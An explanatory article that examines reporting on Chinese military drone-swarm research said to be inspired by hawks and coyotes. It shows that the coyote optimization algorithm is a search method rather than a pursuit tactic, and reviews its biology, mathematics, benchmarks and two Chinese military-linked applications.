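# Coyote-inspired pursuit and robot dogs in China's military AI research

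## What did the January 2026 report say about coyotes and ground robots?

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wants groups of drones and ground robots that can fight together with little human direction. Some Chinese engineers who write software for such groups take ideas from animals that hunt, flock or travel together. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal described this research under a headline that named hawks and coyotes, and within days other outlets presented the coyote as a model for Chinese military machines. The headline makes the extent of the coyote research look much clearer than it is.

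The coverage mentions robot dogs, which are four-legged robots, more than any other ground machine. Chinese manufacturers and state media call the larger military versions, some of which are armed, "robot wolves". Both are unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), robots that move on land on wheels, tracks or legs with nobody aboard.

Swarm intelligence covers methods by which many simple agents, each following local rules, produce coordinated behaviour or solve a problem together. In the review article *From animal collective behaviors to swarm robotic cooperation*, Duan Haibin, a professor at Beihang University in Beijing, writes that schools of fish, packs of wolves and flocks of birds owe their order to simple rules of interaction between individuals. In Boids, a computer model from the 1980s, each simulated bird steers away from neighbours that come too close, matches the heading of the birds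 around it, and drifts toward the middle of the group. These rules are enough to form a flock without a leader. Such a group appeals to militaries because it has no single machine whose loss would stop it. *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms*, a Chinese review from January 2026, defines animal-based swarm intelligence partly by its lack of a central command and its ability to keep working under disturbance.

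Engineers also borrow from animals to design search procedures. In particle swarm optimization, one of the older methods that the 2026 review covers, a computer holds many candidate answers to a problem, such as possible routes for an aircraft, and shifts each one toward the best answers found so far, roughly as birds might converge on food. The "birds" are lists of numbers, and a planner can use the procedure to route a single aircraft. An algorithm named after an animal may therefore control how machines move around one another or only help someone search for a good plan, a difference that matters a lot in the case of coyotes.

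Much of the Chinese work comes from universities. Beihang is a civilian university that publishes in international journals, but BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons* describes it as one of seven with strong links to the military. The seven are known as the Seven Sons of National Defense. A Reuters investigation, carried by the Taipei Times (2025) in October, found a patent filing in which Beihang uses DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, to improve the decisions of drone swarms that target "low, slow, small" threats, military shorthand for drones and light aircraft.

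### The article and its sources

Josh Chin's article for the Journal went online on 24 January 2026, according to a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026), which uses the article's headline. Chin quotes a CSET researcher, Sam Bresnick. The Hoover Institution lists the article under 26 January, when it appeared in print. It ran on the front page as "China Plots AI-Driven Military", according to a reader's blog post, Brane Space's *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* (2026).

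According to BGR, Chin drew on patent filings, government tenders and university research papers. A patent filing describes a method that its inventors want to own, and a tender describes something a buyer wants, whether or not anyone can make it. A research paper comes closest to a demonstration, but only under conditions the researchers chose, and swarm algorithms are often tested only in simulation. Three months earlier, Reuters had found, in two dozen similar tenders and patents, that the PLA was trying to build drones that recognise and track targets and work in formation with little human intervention. Reuters said it could not independently verify researchers' claims.

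According to Brane Space, the Chinese plans that CSET had seen included a UGV that would blast its target with sound at 400 decibels, enough to rupture eardrums. An ordinary sound wave in air at sea level cannot exceed about 194 decibels, so either somebody copied the figure wrongly or the plan asked for something that nobody can build. Bresnick thought the military wanted to learn whether "some company" could deliver such a thing for production at scale.

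The PLA's interest in robotics and swarming predates the article. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, already described significant Chinese investment in both. She found that the weapons China advertised as autonomous or "intelligentized" had grown out of its existing strengths in unmanned vehicles and missiles, and that outsiders had difficulty judging how sophisticated they were. Chin mainly added details about the scale of the patenting and the animal-inspired research.

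### Headline, subheading and body

The online headline lists coyotes among the animals from which China's AI-controlled weapons learn. The subheading, reproduced in Ground News' *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons with Learning from Hawks, Coyotes*, describes the Chinese military's main interests as drone swarms able to hunt down single victims and "robots that can chase down enemies". It doesn't mention coyotes, specify the type of robot, or indicate whether such a robot exists. Readers who take the two lines together will probably picture a pack of robots running people down as coyotes run down prey, but neither line makes that claim.

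The body of the Journal's article seems to have been more cautious. Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, the summary that follows the article most closely, mentions coyotes once. After an example about hawks, it describes other Chinese research that adjusts algorithms according to the behaviour of ants, sheep, coyotes and whales, with "theoretical improvements" in how unmanned systems cooperate. BGR lists the same four animals in the same order but omits the word "theoretical". The matching order suggests that the list appeared in the Journal's text.

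The claimed improvement is theoretical, meaning a better result in a calculation or a simulation. Cooperation covers much more than pursuit. It can mean dividing targets among several aircraft, keeping radio links open, or planning routes that do not cross. The phrase "unmanned systems" does not refer specifically to ground robots. Neither Inbox.lv nor BGR connects the coyotes with a particular university, paper or patent.

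Ants and whales, which are also on the list, have well-known search algorithms named after them, and the coyote optimization algorithm dates from 2018. All three belong to the same family as particle swarm optimization. Chin's mention of coyotes probably refers at least partly to this coyote algorithm and its descendants, though this is an inference.

Ground robots feature more clearly in the article, but for other reasons. In a passage quoted by Brane Space, Chin writes that the PLA is "intensely focused" on using AI to deploy "swarms of drones, robot dogs and other autonomous systems". The aim would be to overwhelm an enemy or put up an impenetrable defence "with minimal human input". Inbox.lv also mentions the robot wolves that China displayed at a parade in September 2025, which their state-owned manufacturer, China South Industries Group, wants to combine with aerial swarms. It discusses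 the wolves and the coyotes in separate passages and doesn't connect them. The subheading mentions a chase, but neither retelling describes a project in which ground robots pursue a target.

### The hawks and the doves

The only animal example that the article describes in any detail is about aircraft. Engineers at Beihang trained defending drones to pick out and destroy the most vulnerable enemy aircraft, as a hawk selects its prey, and trained attacking drones to evade them like doves. In a five-on-five simulation, the hawks destroyed all the doves in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent for the research in April 2024.

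Beihang's own publications show more clearly what "learning from hawks" involves. In English, their birds are sometimes called eagles and pigeons, because one Chinese word covers hawks and eagles and another covers pigeons and doves. The closest match to Chin's example is *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023), by researchers at Beihang and Peng Cheng Laboratory. Some drones attack a target and others defend it. The defenders choose whom to pursue, and how, by rules based on the way hawks hunt. The attackers' motion is based on a model of pigeons flying home in a group, not escaping a predator. Each drone makes its own decisions. The researchers calculate how long an interception takes and draw lines of equal time, which show where the defenders can win. The hawk rules achieved a higher win rate and more captures than rival methods. The birds and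 their roles fit the article well, but the paper's abstract mentions neither a five-against-five contest nor a patent, so it is unclear whether this is the same work.

The hawks in these publications are equations, which sometimes have little to do with hawks, though Brane Space understood the Chinese engineers to be using actual birds. An earlier patent filing from Beihang University, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (2021), lists Duan as its first inventor. Inbox.lv credits him with leading the hawk-and-pigeon modelling. In the filing, a blue drone swarm attacks a base and a red swarm defends it. The software first controls how the drones move. It then draws up a table of payoffs for each pairing of a red strategy with a blue one, and calculates the probabilities with which each side should mix its strategies. This calculation is standard game theory.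 Biologists had long used the name "hawk-dove game" for contests between fighting and yielding, where hawk and dove are strategies and need not involve birds. The animals in the filing may be little more than a label, at least for the choice of strategy. The inventors ran their example in MATLAB, a program for numerical computing, on a computer with eight gigabytes of memory.

Another Beihang paper, *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method imitating the pursuit evasion behavior* (2024), is more mathematical but contains about as much zoology. Its method divides the drones into groups and assigns them opponents, then treats the fight as a differential game, in which both sides adjust their movements continuously. The researchers define a value function, which gives the outcome from any position if both sides play as well as they can. They show that it satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs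 equation, the standard condition for optimal play in such games. It follows that each side has a strategy that it cannot improve on as long as the other side keeps to its own. The researchers also tested their method in simulation.

### What the patent figures count

Chinese defence contractors, military institutes and military-linked universities have published at least 930 patent applications related to swarm intelligence since the beginning of 2022, according to Inbox.lv's account of the Journal's count. The figure for the United States over the same period is about 60, and Chinese organisations filed at least 10 of those. Nearly every retelling uses this ratio of more than fifteen to one.

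Patent offices normally publish an application before deciding whether to grant it, so the 930 filings are claims to inventions, not necessarily granted patents. An application can cover a method that has run only on an office computer, as Beihang's 2021 filing did, though that filing is too early to be in the count. The total covers swarm intelligence in general. It does not separate aircraft from ground robots or show how many filings involve coyotes, or animals at all.

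The Chinese and American figures also measure different things. The Chinese figure covers only applicants with military ties, while the American figure covers all filings published in the United States, whoever made them. BGR described the American filings as patents "by U.S. engineers", and DroneXL, a drone news site, repeated this, though at least a sixth of them were Chinese. Both governments can also keep military inventions out of the public record, and an American contractor may have reasons not to patent what it sells to the Pentagon. Even so, the gap is large enough to be decent evidence that Chinese defence institutions put far more swarm research into public patent filings than anyone does in the United States. It is weak evidence about which country has the better swarms.

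### How the coyote changed in the retelling

BGR's list of four animals stays close to the Journal's, but its introduction says Chinese researchers are putting the behaviour of "hawks, wolves, and coyotes" into AI systems to teach drones to hunt and evade. The introduction leaves out the ants, sheep and whales and names only predators. The wolves seem to come from a product name rather than from an animal anyone studied, because the only wolves in Inbox.lv's summary are the machines from the parade.

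DroneXL, which took its story from BGR and credits it, says in a passage on how animals hunt together that "Coyotes coordinate angles of approach" and that such behaviours translate well into the logic of swarms. No other retelling comes as close to describing coyote-inspired pursuit. DroneXL gives no source for the line about coyotes, and BGR's article doesn't mention angles. The line is about coyotes in the wild and does not attribute the tactic to any Chinese algorithm, though a reader could reasonably think it does.

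The technology site eWeek described the coyote in nearly the opposite way. Curry (2026), in *China’s Military Labs Build ‘Apex Predator’ Drones, Robot Packs*, writes that machines in some scenarios adopt survival strategies observed in coyotes, evading more serious threats and avoiding detection by them. He cites the Journal for the role of the Seven Sons in the growth of military patents, but gives no source for the claim about coyotes. In the Journal's example the doves did the evading, and their behavior may have been attributed to coyotes by mistake. Curry also places the study of hawks, wolves and coyotes at a single military-linked university, whereas BGR refers to researchers across the country.

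Retelling also made the technology sound more advanced. Chin had called military use of advanced, self-teaching AI "still in its infancy and shrouded in secrecy", and an engineer he quoted said the main difficulty was getting such algorithms to work on real drones. OECD's *China Develops AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons Inspired by Animal Behavior* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the swarms as "actively tested and deployed". The discrepancy illustrates why the OECD warns readers not to take the database's contents as its official view.

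Curry is the only one of these writers to connect coyotes with four-legged robots. He says the university researchers simulated how both drones and "quadrupedal robots" should act when they meet an enemy. But he names wolves when he describes how the robots would hunt by spreading out over a wide area to intercept a target, and he gives no source for that either.

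## How do coyotes hunt, and what does the coyote algorithm take from them?

Coyotes, smaller relatives of the wolf, live across most of North America and weigh between 9 and 23 kilograms. At that size they can eat anything from mice to deer, according to *Home range size, vegetation density, and season influences prey use by coyotes*, and in summer and autumn they also eat fruit. How they hunt depends on the prey, so engineers have no single coyote tactic to copy. The best-known coyote algorithm is based on how coyote packs are organised rather than how they hunt.

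### Hunting alone, in packs and with badgers

Coyotes mostly hunt small mammals alone, even when they belong to a pack, because a vole feeds only one coyote and a second hunter would help little. Gese, Ruff and Crabtree (1995), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic factors influencing coyote predation of small mammals*, watched 54 coyotes in Yellowstone National Park for 2,507 hours, 49 of them from five resident packs. The coyotes detected prey 6,433 times, tried to catch it 4,439 times and succeeded 1,545 times, or in about 35% of attempts. Pups detected and attacked prey more often than the higher-ranking adults did. Coyotes also tend to do better in short grass than in tall, and in shallow snow than in deep.

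Coyotes more often hunt in pairs or packs when the prey is the size of a deer, especially in winter, when snow slows the prey. Group size therefore tends to rise with prey size, but only loosely. A pack is usually a family that shares a territory, and several coyotes can defend a carcass better than one, so a large group around a dead deer may not have killed it together.

Biologists long thought that coyotes rarely killed adult deer and mostly scavenged carcasses left by hunters or cars. More recent research in the southeastern United States suggests that coyotes can kill adults at any time of year. At Fort Bragg, an army base in North Carolina, researchers documented coyotes killing adult female deer, and *Do Biological and Bedsite Characteristics Influence Survival of Neonatal White-Tailed Deer?* links the low survival of fawns there to a decline in the deer population. Coyotes may hardly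 have to chase a fawn, because newborns lie hidden in vegetation and the main difficulty is finding them. The same is largely true of pronghorn fawns, though healthy adult pronghorn can outrun any coyote.

Prey's group size and ability to fight back also affect what a coyote can catch. *Diet selection in the Coyote Canis latrans* scores prey species by group size, from solitary animals to herds of more than 25, and by the danger they pose to a coyote, from none to possible death.

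Coyotes' best-documented teamwork is with American badgers, with which they sometimes hunt ground squirrels and prairie dogs. The coyote chases a rodent that runs, and the badger digs after one that goes underground, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spotted! A Coyote and Badger Hunting Together*. This is the closest coyotes come to closing off a target's escape routes, but it involves one coyote and one badger, not a pack.

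Much of the evidence that coyotes hunt with badgers comes from Steven Minta, a badger biologist who worked on the National Elk Refuge in Wyoming. Far more coyotes there hunted with badgers than alone, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *The Benefits of Badgers*. The refuge may be unusual, since *Hunting associations of American badgers (Taxidea taxus) and coyotes (Canis latrans)*, a camera-trap study, describes the partnership as occasional. *Coyote use of prairie dog colonies* (Windell, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) found that coyotes used the colonies most in areas badgers also used. This is consistent with joint hunting, but both predators might simply go where the prey is.

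The measured benefit of hunting together is smaller than popular accounts suggest. The web page *badgers and coyotes hunting together* reproduces part of the abstract of the 1992 paper by Minta and two co-authors, which reports that coyotes with badgers ate prey at a higher rate (P = 0.09). If the badgers made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time, and biologists usually require less than 5%. Badgers spent more time active below ground when a coyote was around (P = 0.02), but nobody saw what they caught there. In *Strange Bedfellows*, a National Parks Conservation Association article, Minta called the badgers' gain "just one of those inferences that we made".

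### The coyote optimization algorithm

Juliano Pierezan and Leandro dos Santos Coelho, two Brazilian engineers, presented the coyote optimization algorithm at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in 2018. It is a metaheuristic, a general trial-and-improvement method for problems too large or too irregular to solve exactly. The user supplies an objective function, a formula that scores every possible answer, and the algorithm looks for the answer with the lowest score. Pierezan's doctoral thesis, *New nature-inspired metaheuristics applied to the constrained optimization*, applies a version of it to running a gas turbine in a Brazilian power station.

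A "coyote" in the algorithm is one candidate answer, like a "bird" in particle swarm optimization. If the problem is to set ten dials on a machine, each coyote is a list of ten settings and the problem has ten dimensions. Pierezan and Coelho call the list the coyote's "social condition" and its score the coyote's adaptation to the environment. *A New Method Based on Time-Varying Filtering Intrinsic Time-Scale Decomposition* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the steps and uses the algorithm to help detect faults in bearings.

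The computer starts by creating coyotes at random within the limits of the problem and dividing them into packs of equal size. In each pack it finds the alpha, the coyote with the best score. It also calculates the pack's "cultural tendency", which is the median of the coyotes' values in each dimension. Because the median is the middle value, one very bad coyote has little effect on it.

Every coyote then gets a proposed new position:

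new = old + r1(alpha − a) + r2(median − b)

Here a and b are the positions of two different pack members picked at random, and r1 and r2 are random weights between 0 and 1. The computer scores the new position and keeps it only if it is better than the old one.

Suppose the task is to find the number x that makes x² as small as possible. The answer is obviously 0, but the algorithm can't see that and can only try numbers and compare their squares. A pack of five coyotes stands at 4, −3, 2, 6 and −1. The alpha is −1, whose square is 1, and the median is 2. For the coyote at 6, let the random choices be a = 4, b = −3, r1 = 0.5 and r2 = 0.2:

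new = 6 + 0.5(−1 − 4) + 0.2(2 − (−3)) = 6 − 2.5 + 1 = 4.5

The square of 4.5 is 20.25, which is less than 36, so the coyote moves to 4.5.

Other random choices would have produced a step in the wrong direction. With the same weights but a = −3 and b = −1, the proposed position is 6 + 1 + 0.6 = 7.6. Its square is 57.76, which is larger than 36, so the coyote stays at 6. A step can lead away from the alpha because the formula measures the alpha's distance from another member of the pack, not from the coyote that is moving. The algorithm therefore relies heavily on the rule that a coyote moves only if the new position is better.

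*Swarm Optimization for Energy-Based Acoustic Source Localization* gives a simpler formula in which each coyote's own position replaces both a and b. With the same weights, the coyote at 6 would go to 1.7. This version always pulls coyotes toward the alpha and the median, so it looks more like a pack gathering round its leader. But it leaves out some of the randomness that can keep a search from settling too early.

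Once all the coyotes in a pack have had their turn, the pack produces one pup. The computer picks two parents at random. For each dimension in the pup's list, it copies the value from either parent or draws a new random value, taking at least one value from each parent. The pup then replaces the oldest coyote in the pack that scores worse than it does. If none scores worse, the pup dies. This keeps the pack the same size while bringing in new values.

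Coyotes can also change packs, with a probability of 0.005 times the square of the number of coyotes in the pack. This gives 12.5% for a pack of five and 98% for a pack of fourteen. Fourteen is the maximum pack size, because the formula would exceed 100% with fifteen. These moves carry good values from one pack to another. Every coyote then grows a year older and the cycle begins again. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the best coyote found as its answer.

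Programmers don't all implement these steps the same way. Thieu (2021), in *Source code for mealpy.swarm_based.COA*, labels his program the original version but uses the mean of the pack where Ma and colleagues use the median. In the example, the mean is 1.6 instead of 2, which changes the new position only slightly, to 4.42. His treatment of pups matters more. The program multiplies the whole pup by a single random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. About two times in three, this brings the pup closer to zero in every dimension, which is an advantage on test problems whose answer is zero. A successful pup also replaces the oldest coyote in the pack, even if that coyote is the alpha.

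### No prey and no chase

None of these steps represents hunting. They don't model prey that moves or tries to escape, speed, angle of approach or the surrounding of a target. The algorithm searches for the lowest point of the objective function, which doesn't move during the search. Ma and colleagues state that the algorithm concentrates on the social structure and cultural exchange of coyotes. Hammam, Soliman and colleagues (2019), in *A Proposed Artificial intelligence Model for Real-Time Human Action Localization and Tracking*, note that the first version leaves out solitary coyotes for simplicity. Those are the coyotes that hunt without a pack.

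The algorithm is a rough model even of coyote social life. It uses the median to represent a pack's shared culture, and a coyote's chance of leaving its pack depends only on the pack's size. In Yellowstone, a coyote's age affected how well it hunted, but in the algorithm age only helps decide which coyote a pup replaces.

Some technical literature nevertheless describes the method as a model of hunting. The 2019 survey *Evolutionary Computation, Optimization and Learning Algorithms for Data Science* presents it as based on how coyotes approach prey and treats it as a special case of the grey wolf optimizer, a better-known algorithm from 2014. The formulas don't support this. A journalist or procurement officer could easily get the idea of coyote-style pursuit from such a summary.

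The grey wolf optimizer does have stages named "encircling" and "hunting", as *Introductory Review of Swarm Intelligence Techniques* (2022) describes. The three best candidate solutions are called the alpha, beta and delta wolves. The location of the best answer, the "prey", is unknown, so the method assumes that these three are the best guide to where it is and moves the other candidates according to their positions. The prey is again a point that does not run away, so the algorithm is a search method rather than a pursuit method, despite its hunting terms. To make real machines surround a moving target, engineers need other tools, including rules for spacing, speed and collision avoidance.

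The abbreviation "COA" adds to the confusion because it also stands for the coati optimization algorithm. Coatis are relatives of the raccoon, and their algorithm does take its theme from hunting. *ICOA*, a 2026 paper on an improved version, explains that half of the candidate solutions move toward the best position found so far, which represents an iguana in a tree. Each of the others moves toward a random position, which represents another iguana, if that position scores better than its own, and away from it otherwise. A Chinese paper or patent that mentions "COA" and hunting may therefore be about the coati algorithm rather than the coyote one.

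Later versions of the coyote algorithm mostly try to improve the search. *Advances in coyote optimization algorithm* (2023) reviews modified and hybrid versions and lists uses in image segmentation, wireless networks and electric power systems. *Development of a Levy flight and FDB based coyote optimization algorithm* (2021) presents a variant said to be "more compatible with nature", but it changes how the pack's tendency is calculated and how pups are born. Another variant does include hunting, but as a risk that hunters will kill the coyotes.

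Coyote and Badger Optimization, which is separate from the 2018 algorithm, does take the two animals' joint hunting as its theme. It is also a way to search for good answers to a mathematical problem.

Hammam and colleagues used the coyote algorithm in a system that detects what a person in a video is doing and then tracks that person from frame to frame. The system does not control a machine's movement. Similar software could give a robot its target's location, but the robot would need a separate method for getting there.

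### The dispute over animal names

Many specialists doubt that algorithms named after animals are new. In *Beyond metaphors*, a comment published in 2026, Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo count more than 500 published algorithms built on metaphors and argue that many of them rename known techniques. They don't object to every borrowing from nature, and they regard ant colony optimization, which Dorigo helped to invent, as one of the early methods that introduced something new. They object to a practice that became common later, in which an author picks a striking behaviour, draws a loose analogy with optimization, invents a vocabulary to match, and then shows that the algorithm outperforms weak or badly tuned rivals on easy problems.

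One of their examples is the grey wolf optimizer. Without the wolf metaphor, they write, it computes central points between good candidates and moves the others toward them, much as particle swarm optimization does. Cuckoo search, with its eggs and nests, is essentially a variation on evolution strategies, a family of methods that dates back to the 1960s and 1970s. In *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) analyzed six algorithms component by component and called them misleading. The list of animals in the Journal's article also included whales, so it probably mixes a method the critics respect, the ant one, with at least one they reject.

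More than 90 researchers signed an open letter against the practice, asking journals to reject new metaphor-based methods unless the authors described them in standard terms, introduced a useful new concept, gave a scientific reason for the metaphor and compared them fairly with the best existing methods. New algorithms still kept appearing, and Campelo and Aranha maintain a catalogue of them. Their paper *Lessons from the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary* mentions algorithms based on volleyball, reincarnation and zombies, though it acknowledges that metaphors can inspire good work. *A Review on Influx of Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2025) also questions the novelty of many of these methods and calls for a more rigorous review before anyone applies them.

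Inventors of new algorithms usually defend their work with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that every search method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so none can be best at everything. Pierezan's thesis uses this argument to justify the continual search for new approaches. *A competitive game optimization algorithm for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle path planning* (Lou, Guan and colleagues, 2024) also uses it to support a drone-routing algorithm modelled on a video game in which players parachute onto a map, collect supplies and fight.

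The theorem is sound, but it supports every algorithm equally, including random guessing. It gives engineers a reason to match the method to the problem. It doesn't show that a new method suits any problem they have, or that nobody has already published the same method under another name.

Fister, Hozjan and colleagues (2026), in *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics*, offer a more careful reply. They accept much of the criticism but think that claims such as "algorithm A is algorithm B" need evidence from the algorithms' behaviour. In their test, two algorithms start from the same set of candidates, and a tuning program adjusts the settings of one to match the other's behaviour as closely as possible. The two count as equivalent if the quality of their results and the paths of their candidates differ by less than 1% on a measure of similarity.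 They tried this with versions of the particle swarm, firefly and bat algorithms on a simple function, the sum of squares, and found a close match hard or even impossible to reach with limited computing power.

That standard is demanding, and it doesn't address the critics' question, which is whether an algorithm contains a new idea. Two methods built on the same idea can still take different paths. Fister and colleagues themselves show that stripped-down versions of the firefly and particle swarm algorithms have the same formula once the terms are rearranged, which gives the critics some support.

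Camacho-Villalón and his co-authors do not name the coyote algorithm, so it would be unfair to call it a proven copy, but its parts resemble older methods. It builds steps from differences between members of a population and keeps a new position only if it is better, which is the core of differential evolution, a method from the 1990s. Coyotes that change packs resemble the migrants in older evolutionary algorithms with several separate populations. The use of the pack's median and the rules for age and death may well be a new combination, though whether that justifies naming an algorithm after a new animal is partly a matter of taste.

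### How well it searches

An algorithm can work well without being original. In *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*, Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024) tested 294 implementations of search algorithms, most of them from libraries of metaphor-based methods, in more than 1.4 million runs on 24 standard test functions in 2, 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. Some of the algorithms consistently did worse than random search, which on one function beat more than 30% of the algorithms. The worst results probably came from faulty programs. But several metaphor-based methods outperformed well-established ones. Cuckoo search did especially well, although earlier work had shown that it contained nothing new.

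Vermetten and colleagues also warn that many such algorithms favour the middle of the search area, which improves their scores on tests whose answer lies there. Thieu's handling of pups would favour the middle whenever the area is centred on zero. Different programs for supposedly the same algorithm sometimes gave very different results, so a score may reflect one program's code more than the published method.

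The most detailed outside test of the coyote algorithm is van der Spoel's (2024) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Illuminating the EC-bestiary*. It compares his own version of the algorithm with random search, particle swarm optimization, an algorithm named after bees, and BIPOP-CMA-ES, a strong standard method, on the same 24 functions. In 2 and 5 dimensions, the coyote algorithm beat BIPOP-CMA-ES overall. As the number of dimensions rose, it fell behind and came to behave much like particle swarm optimization. In 40 dimensions, it did worse than random search early in the run before overtaking it. Even in 40 dimensions, it did very well on two functions with many scattered peaks, but it lost to random search on another difficult function.

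Van der Spoel also looked at what the packs contribute. Separate packs should explore different regions, so that if one gets stuck the others can carry on. On one of the functions where the algorithm scored best, all the packs converged in much the same way and got stuck at the same point, short of the true answer. On the function where it lost to random search, the packs stayed scattered and never converged. If this happens on other problems too, the packs, which are the main difference between the coyote algorithm and particle swarms, add less than the algorithm's inventors hoped.

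Van der Spoel's thesis is limited because he averaged only five runs per function and had to fill gaps in the original paper, which doesn't explain how a coyote chooses its new pack. He tried two rules and preferred the one that kept the packs about equal in size. His findings are less favourable than those of Pierezan, who reports in a separate thesis that the algorithm beat other nature-inspired methods with 95% statistical confidence and calls it promising for problems with many dimensions. They used different rivals and tests, so both results can be correct. Van der Spoel's comparison is tougher because it includes BIPOP-CMA-ES, which performed best overall in the tests by Vermetten and colleagues.

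The number of dimensions matters for military uses such as route planning. Choosing a route with ten free turning points on a map is a 20-dimensional problem, because each point has two coordinates, and planning for several vehicles at once multiplies that number. A planner who wants the best available search method would have to test the coyote algorithm against strong general-purpose methods on the actual routes, because beating the grey wolf and firefly algorithms would be weak evidence.

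## Which Chinese institutions have used coyote and wolf models?

Two Chinese papers apply the coyote algorithm to machines of military interest. One, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, a civilian university with close ties to defence research, uses it to plan routes for a drone. The other, from a PLA naval academy, uses it to organise the radio network of a group of loitering munitions, weapons that circle over an area before they attack. Neither paper involves a ground robot or a chase. Chinese engineers have used wolf models much more, and some of that research concerns surrounding a target, but nearly all of it is about aircraft.

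### A route for a drone

Chen and Meng (2022), in *基于自适应郊狼算法的无人机离线航迹规划*, treat drone route planning as a search problem. Chen was a master's student, and Meng is a professor who works on mission planning and guidance for aircraft. In their algorithm, each coyote represents one possible route. A computer plans the whole route "offline", before take-off, using available information about the terrain and the dangers along the way. The objective function in such problems usually combines several criteria. In *A Novel Multi-Strategy Hybrid Gray Wolf Optimization for Multi-UAV Cooperative Path Planning* (2026), for example, a good route is short, keeps the aircraft low and steady, and stays out of threat zones.

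The original coyote algorithm has one formula for moving a coyote. Chen and Meng designed four ways of moving and a learning mechanism that chooses among them during the search. They also added Lévy flights, which are random walks with many short steps and an occasional very long one. A long step can move a candidate route out of a region where the search has got stuck. They cite a study of Lévy movement in marine predators, so this part of the algorithm draws more on research into those animals than on coyote behavior.

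They first tested the new version on 30 standard mathematical functions against the original coyote algorithm, particle swarm optimization, a genetic algorithm and the grey wolf optimizer. They ranked the five methods from best to worst on each function. The new version had an average rank of 1.30, followed by the original coyote algorithm at 2.13, the genetic algorithm at 3.27, particle swarm optimization at 3.40 and the grey wolf optimizer at 4.83. The new version got a better average result than the original on 25 functions, tied on one and did worse on four.

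Some of these ranks don't match the published results. On the tenth function, the original coyote algorithm has the worst average of the five, 8,927, but is ranked second. On the second function, the new version has the worst average but is ranked fourth. Re-ranking the methods by their averages, allowing for one obvious misprint, gives the new version an average rank of 1.40 and the original 2.27. The order of the five methods stays the same, so the mistakes barely affect the conclusion.

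The choice of comparison algorithms matters more, because none of the four is a strong general-purpose method like BIPOP-CMA-ES. Chen and Meng have good evidence that they improved the coyote algorithm, but much less evidence that a drone planner should choose it.

They then used the algorithm to plan simulated routes with different numbers of dimensions, and concluded that it could handle them. The method could not follow a target that moves unpredictably, because the computer fixes the route before take-off. The journal's record lists no grant for the research.

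### A radio network for loitering munitions

The second paper, *Swarm intelligence based clustering and localizing methods for loitering munitions* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), has a much clearer military purpose. Its six authors all worked at the School of Ordnance Engineering of the PLA's Naval University of Engineering in Wuhan. It deals with a group of munitions that has lost satellite navigation, as could happen if an enemy jams the signal. The munitions must determine their positions and pass data back to a base station, while the radio links between them keep changing and some are missing.

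The researchers use one search algorithm, a hybrid of the coyote algorithm and the grey wolf optimizer, for several parts of this problem. The first is location. In the usual version of the task, a munition measures its distance to several neighbours whose positions it knows. Each distance places it somewhere on a sphere around that neighbour. With perfect measurements all the spheres would meet at one point, but real measurements contain errors, so a computer looks for the position x with the smallest total mismatch:

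mismatch = (|x − p1| − d1)² + (|x − p2| − d2)² + ...

Here p1 and p2 are the neighbours' positions, d1 and d2 are the measured distances, and |x − p1| is the distance from x to the first neighbour. The formula is an objective function, and each "coyote" or "wolf" is a guess at x.

Wu and colleagues shrink the region that the algorithm has to search by drawing cubes around a munition's neighbours. In an invented example, a munition within 3 kilometres of a neighbour must lie in a cube with 6-kilometre sides centred on that neighbour, a volume of 216 cubic kilometres. If it is also within 3 kilometres of a second neighbour, 4 kilometres east of the first, it must lie where the two cubes overlap, a volume of 72 cubic kilometres.

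The scheme then divides the munitions into groups, a step called clustering. Each group has a head that collects its members' data and sends them on, so most munitions can save energy by transmitting only over short distances. The researchers also built a model for choosing the number of groups. Finally, the hybrid algorithm lays out a tree of radio links from the group heads to the base station. It does this with compressed sensing, which reconstructs data from fewer measurements than usual when the data contain enough redundancy. In simulations, the whole scheme outperformed other popular algorithms.

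A group head relays radio signals. It does not lead an attack, and the algorithm does not tell the munitions how to fly around a target. The problem is not exclusively military, since *Localization and Clustering Based on Swarm Intelligence in UAV Networks* tackles the same two tasks for drones that restore communications after a disaster. Weapons designers also care about it. 邹, 常 and colleagues (2026) review loitering-munition swarms in *巡飞集群作战系统关键技术综述* and treat improvised radio networks as one of the key technologies, alongside perception, mission planning and guidance.

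The hybrid seems to have a civilian origin. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), all from Henan Normal University, had already combined an improved coyote algorithm with a simplified grey wolf optimizer in *灰狼与郊狼混合优化算法及其聚类优化*. They mixed the two using a "sinusoidal crossover", a rule based on the sine function. Wu and colleagues describe their hybrid in almost exactly these terms. The naval engineers probably adapted the Henan method, although the two groups could have developed similar combinations independently. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, a civilian fund, and Henan province paid for the earlier research.

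The Henan group tested its hybrid more thoroughly than Chen and Meng tested theirs. On 30 functions in 30 dimensions, the Henan hybrid had an average rank of 1.73 among ten algorithms, compared with 5.27 for the original coyote algorithm and 9.10 for the grey wolf optimizer. The hybrid beat the original coyote algorithm on 27 of the 30 functions.

The researchers also tested the two halves separately, in a comparison of seven versions. The complete hybrid had an average rank of 2.20, the improved coyote half alone 3.07, the simplified wolf half alone 4.93 and the original coyote algorithm 5.23. Most of the gain therefore came from the changes to the coyote half. One of those changes replaced the formula for moving a coyote, which Pierezan and Coelho had based partly on coyote packs, with one that steers toward the best answer found so far by any pack.

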